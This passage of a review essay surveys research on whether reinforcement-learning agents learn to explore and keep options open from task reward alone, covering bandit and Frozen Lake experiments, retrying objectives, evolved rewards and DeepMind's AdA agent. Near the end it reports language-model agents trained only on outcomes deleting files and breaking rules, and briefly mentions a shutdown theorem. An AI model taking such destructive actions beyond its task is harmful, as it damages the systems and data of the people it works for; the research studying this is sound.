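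One set of tasks consisted of three-armed bandits. The other used Frozen Lake, a small grid with a goal and several holes, where the agent earned 1/t for reaching the goal in t steps and nothing for falling into a hole. In both sets, a score of 0 means the agent did as well as random actions, and a score of 1 means it did as well as an oracle that already knew the best strategy.

The bandit results include two standard methods for comparison. Epsilon-greedy usually picks the best arm so far but sometimes picks at random. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout for each arm from the current posterior distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw.

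| Average episodes per task | Epsilon-greedy, bandit | Thompson sampling, bandit | Language model, bandit | Language model, Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.066 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

The language model did better than both standard methods, and its advantage over Thompson sampling was largest on short tasks. Thompson sampling is designed for good long-run results, so it can explore too much when little time remains.

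With one episode per task, the model's bandit score was indistinguishable from random choice. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration needs repetition. The reasoning is sound, but this score doesn't test it, because no strategy can beat random choice if the arms change after every choice. An agent that kept exploring would score the same as one that had stopped.

The memory results are more informative because the tasks still repeated about 30 times and a better strategy was available. Memory here means how many tokens, or small units of text, the model could see.

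| Memory in tokens | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 | −0.052 | – |

In the bandit, performance collapsed only at 32 tokens. Episodes in Frozen Lake take up more text, and the score had already fallen to 0.120 at 256 tokens. (The paper's text puts the best Frozen Lake result at 55.2% of the gap between random and oracle, which doesn't match the 0.670 in its tables.)

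Rentschler and Roberts also tracked where the agent went in one grid over ten runs. It spent 9.1% of its time steps in holes during the first three episodes, 2.0% in the next four and 0.2% after that. The agent avoided the holes once its memory held evidence of where they were. Falling in had removed its chance of a reward for that episode. But it searched poorly in some runs, either never finding the goal or wasting most of its time walking into walls.

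### Exploration without a reason to explore

To remove the third condition, the researchers changed the training so that each action got credit only for rewards in the same episode. Information that would help only in later episodes then had no value to the agent. Surprisingly, the bandit agent still did about as well as before, and the Frozen Lake score fell only from 0.670 to 0.408.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the language model unintentionally behaves somewhat like Thompson sampling. Its reward predictions shift with irrelevant details in a long record, much as if it were drawing them at random, whereas a network trained to predict rewards should output an average and so favour the same arm every time. When they ran the same bandit repeatedly with different random histories in the model's memory, its choices varied widely at first and became consistent as it gained experience.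 They call the effect pseudo-Thompson sampling and acknowledge that they haven't established the mechanism theoretically.

If this explanation is right, the agent tried different arms because its estimates were unstable, and it gained information only as a by-product. In Frozen Lake, the agent also had an ordinary reason to search, because it could still find the goal before the current episode ended.

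Two features of the experiment make it harder to tell deliberate exploration from lucky variation. First, all the training data came from random actions, so the agent never had to explore in order to learn. Second, Rentschler and Roberts measured exploration mainly by total reward and didn't include a purely greedy strategy among the baselines, though such a strategy often came close to the best methods in the bandit problems of Duan and colleagues. The memory results show that the model used what it had seen, but not that it chose actions to gain information.

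### Credit for the best of several tries

Another way to get exploration without a bonus is to change how training scores a policy. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, let the policy choose M times and count only the best result:

score = average of max(value of choice 1, …, value of choice M)

The average covers both the policy's random choices and the agent's uncertainty about each action's value. When M is 1, this is the ordinary objective.

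In one example, exactly one of two arms gives a reward of 1, and there is a 75% chance that it is the second arm. Under the ordinary objective, the best policy always chooses the second arm and earns 0.75 on average. With M = 2, the objective counts only the better of two tries, and the best policy chooses the second arm 75% of the time. This raises the average of the better try to 0.81 but lowers the average reward per try to 0.63. The method adds no bonus, but its objective still rewards variety, because a bad try doesn't lower the score if the other one goes well. Its results therefore can't show what ordinary multitask reward would produce.

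Suppose an agent in the trap-and-hub world gets two complete runs without knowing the task. It chooses a resting place for each run at random from the same policy and keeps the better result. It succeeds 36% of the time if it chooses evenly among all five places, and 35% of the time if it leaves out the trap and chooses evenly among the other four. The retrying objective therefore favours entering the trap in one run out of five, much as state entropy does.

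An agent usually can't replay a state several times, so the researchers' algorithm works out the best of several tries from learned estimates of each action's value. M need not be a whole number, and the algorithm did best on four simplified Atari games with M between 1.2 and 1.4. In Craftax, a survival game, it earned 11.87% of the maximum reward. A standard algorithm earned 9.31% without a bonus for acting randomly and up to 11.85% with one. Nishimori and colleagues say the behaviour they observed looked more like random variation than planned information-gathering.

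### Searching for a useful reward

Task reward might also shape an agent indirectly, by determining what else it finds rewarding. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, studied this by analogy with evolution. Their program searched for the reward function that led learning agents to the highest average fitness:

best reward = the r that maximises the average fitness of agents that learn from r

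For each candidate reward, the program trained new agents on that reward in randomly drawn environments and recorded their fitness. The agents received fitness as a signal only if the candidate reward happened to match it.

In the first experiment, food and water were in different corners of a 6-by-6 grid. An agent's fitness rose by 1 for every step it wasn't hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The search covered 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best purely fitness-based reward also penalised thirst. The best penalty was only 0.04. With a much larger one, agents drank so often that they didn't eat enough.

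The second experiment had two boxes that could hold food, which escaped unless the agent ate it one step after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of an agent's life and held food for the next 10,000. The best reward gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 in most other situations. Agents with this reward practised opening the boxes while they were empty and could feed themselves as soon as food appeared, whereas agents with a fitness-based reward had to start learning then.

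This kind of play helped only in moderation. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer account of the work by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, reports that some reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open more often than the best reward function did, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

These results support the idea that selection for one outcome can produce a liking for others that are only indirectly useful. Salge and colleagues' hypothesis that evolution favoured empowerment has the same form. But the search found likings for specific things that helped the agent eat. Eating raised fitness in every environment, drinking restored the ability to eat, and opening boxes was the only way to get food. The candidate rewards could depend only on hunger, thirst and the state of the boxes, so the search could not have found a reward for the number of outcomes within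 reach. The experiments tested whether useful intermediate goals emerge, not whether a general preference for keeping options open does.

### Dead ends on unfamiliar tasks

A better place to look for option-keeping is an agent trained on a huge variety of tasks, some of which it can ruin. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained such an agent, AdA, for *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). AdA trained in XLand, a simulated 3D environment that allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. In each task, the agent sees its goal, such as holding a black cube, and earns reward only while it meets that goal.

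As in ULEE's grid worlds, objects in AdA's tasks can change when they come together, and the rules for this differ between tasks. AdA often can't see these rules. It gets several attempts at each task and keeps its memory when the world resets between them.

AdA trained with up to six attempts per task. The training program favoured tasks of suitable difficulty, and early in training AdA partly imitated a smaller agent trained the same way. Neither the task selection nor the imitation rewarded AdA for seeking novelty or keeping its options open. AdA improved with further attempts on over 80% of 1,000 tasks it had never seen. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players. This is strong evidence that task reward can produce information-gathering in complicated new worlds.

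Training agents to experiment reliably may still be hard. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) tests whether today's most capable general-purpose agents can run experiments to get the information they need. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 41.4% of its 35 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 35.7%. These models have had many kinds of training, so their scores are weak evidence about the effect of task reward in particular.

Several of AdA's hand-made tasks contain dead ends. In one, a hidden rule creates the black cube that AdA needs, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. A harder version has several rules that make the task unsolvable until the next reset. With only one or two attempts, AdA tried different combinations of objects until it found the solution or reached a dead end. With more attempts, it avoided combinations that had failed and reached the goal faster.

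When the rules are hidden, AdA has no way to identify a dead-end combination before trying it, so reaching one doesn't show carelessness. In versions where the rules are visible, avoiding dead ends is part of reaching a known goal. AdA is always given its goal at the start, so the only possible uncertainty is about how the world works. This removes one of the main reasons for keeping options open.

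A more direct test of caution relies on the fact that AdA can see how many attempts it will get. An agent that took this into account might be careful when it has only one attempt and experiment more freely when it has eight, since a dead end would then ruin only one of them. But AdA's first-attempt scores across the 1,000 test tasks were almost identical under the two conditions.

AdA could have behaved differently and still earned the same score, and most of these tasks weren't designed around dead ends. Even so, the result gives no sign that AdA adjusted its caution to how permanent a mistake would be. The team suggests that this may be the best policy for XLand's tasks, or that training discouraged AdA from giving up reward in early attempts, because every attempt counted towards the total and later rewards were discounted.

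AdA carried some habits into new tasks. In two otherwise identical worlds, the path to a yellow cube went right and the path to a black cube went left. AdA did worse when it had to find the yellow cube, because it tended to head for the black one, which was a dead end in that task. The team thinks the agent had learned to favour either black cubes or objects on its left. An agent trained on an earlier version of XLand had a more general fallback, which was to keep rearranging objects until it met its goal, according to *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). That version lacked rules that destroy objects, so rearranging them was less likely to ruin the task.

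None of the experiments above directly tested whether agents trained on many tasks keep their options open. A direct test would give an agent a choice between a reversible and an irreversible move that serve the task equally well, and record which one it takes.

### Permanent mistakes that cost no reward

Training on task reward has difficulty with choices of that kind. Many current systems learn by comparing several attempts at the same task. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely. Suppose four attempts succeed, but one of them permanently deletes a folder unrelated to the task. Each attempt earns 1, so the average is 1, every difference is zero, and training does nothing to discourage the deletion.

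Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, measured how language-model agents behave when rewarded only for task outcomes. In simulated system administration and customer service, the agents learned to do the tasks, but in nearly every episode they broke rules that didn't affect success, such as reading a file before changing it. In a second test, a 4-billion-parameter model ran real commands in an isolated computer system. After training on outcomes alone, it took 3.71 harmful actions per episode, such as deleting files. After training with an added penalty for such actions, it took 0.66.

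The penalty didn't make the agent passive. The penalized agent took about 13 productive actions per episode, compared with 4 for the agent trained only on outcomes. But both agents succeeded at only about one task in ten. The outcome-only agent had learned little from reward, and a more capable one might discover that deleting files gets in the way of its work. The comparison shows that agents don't automatically learn to avoid permanent damage from tasks where damage doesn't reduce their reward, but not whether training on outcomes increased the harm or merely failed to reduce it.

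Shaik and Venkataraman's paired tasks isolate the effect of permanence more cleanly. Both tasks in a pair have the same layout, rewards and penalties, and differ only in whether the agent can recover from a mistake. In their tabletop task, agents that trained without resets pushed the object off the table as often when the loss was permanent as when a shelf caught it. But an agent that has lost its object for good can't keep practising, so it has little chance to learn caution from the experience.

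In another of their tasks, a moving point could get stuck in a region with a strong inward pull. One agent, which planned with a learned model, eventually learned to reach its goal without getting stuck by crossing the region at high speed. This is a different skill from keeping a safe distance from the hazard. Each of these agents trained on a single known task.

When two moves earn the same reward, an agent can't learn directly from task reward to prefer the one that leaves more options open. It would have to learn that preference on tasks where keeping options open increases reward, for instance because the agent learns its goal late, and then carry the preference over to tasks where keeping options open brings no extra reward.

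How far habits carry over also matters for Krakovna and Kramar's shutdown theorem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that the theorem treats every reward function that fits the training as equally likely, but AdA's attraction to the black cube suggests that training can leave an agent with quite particular preferences.

Caution can be just as narrow, even when designers train for it directly. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), language models learned to ask for confirmation before using tools with risky effects. Models that had never seen a description of those effects tied the habit to the tools' names and lost much of it when they were given unfamiliar tools.
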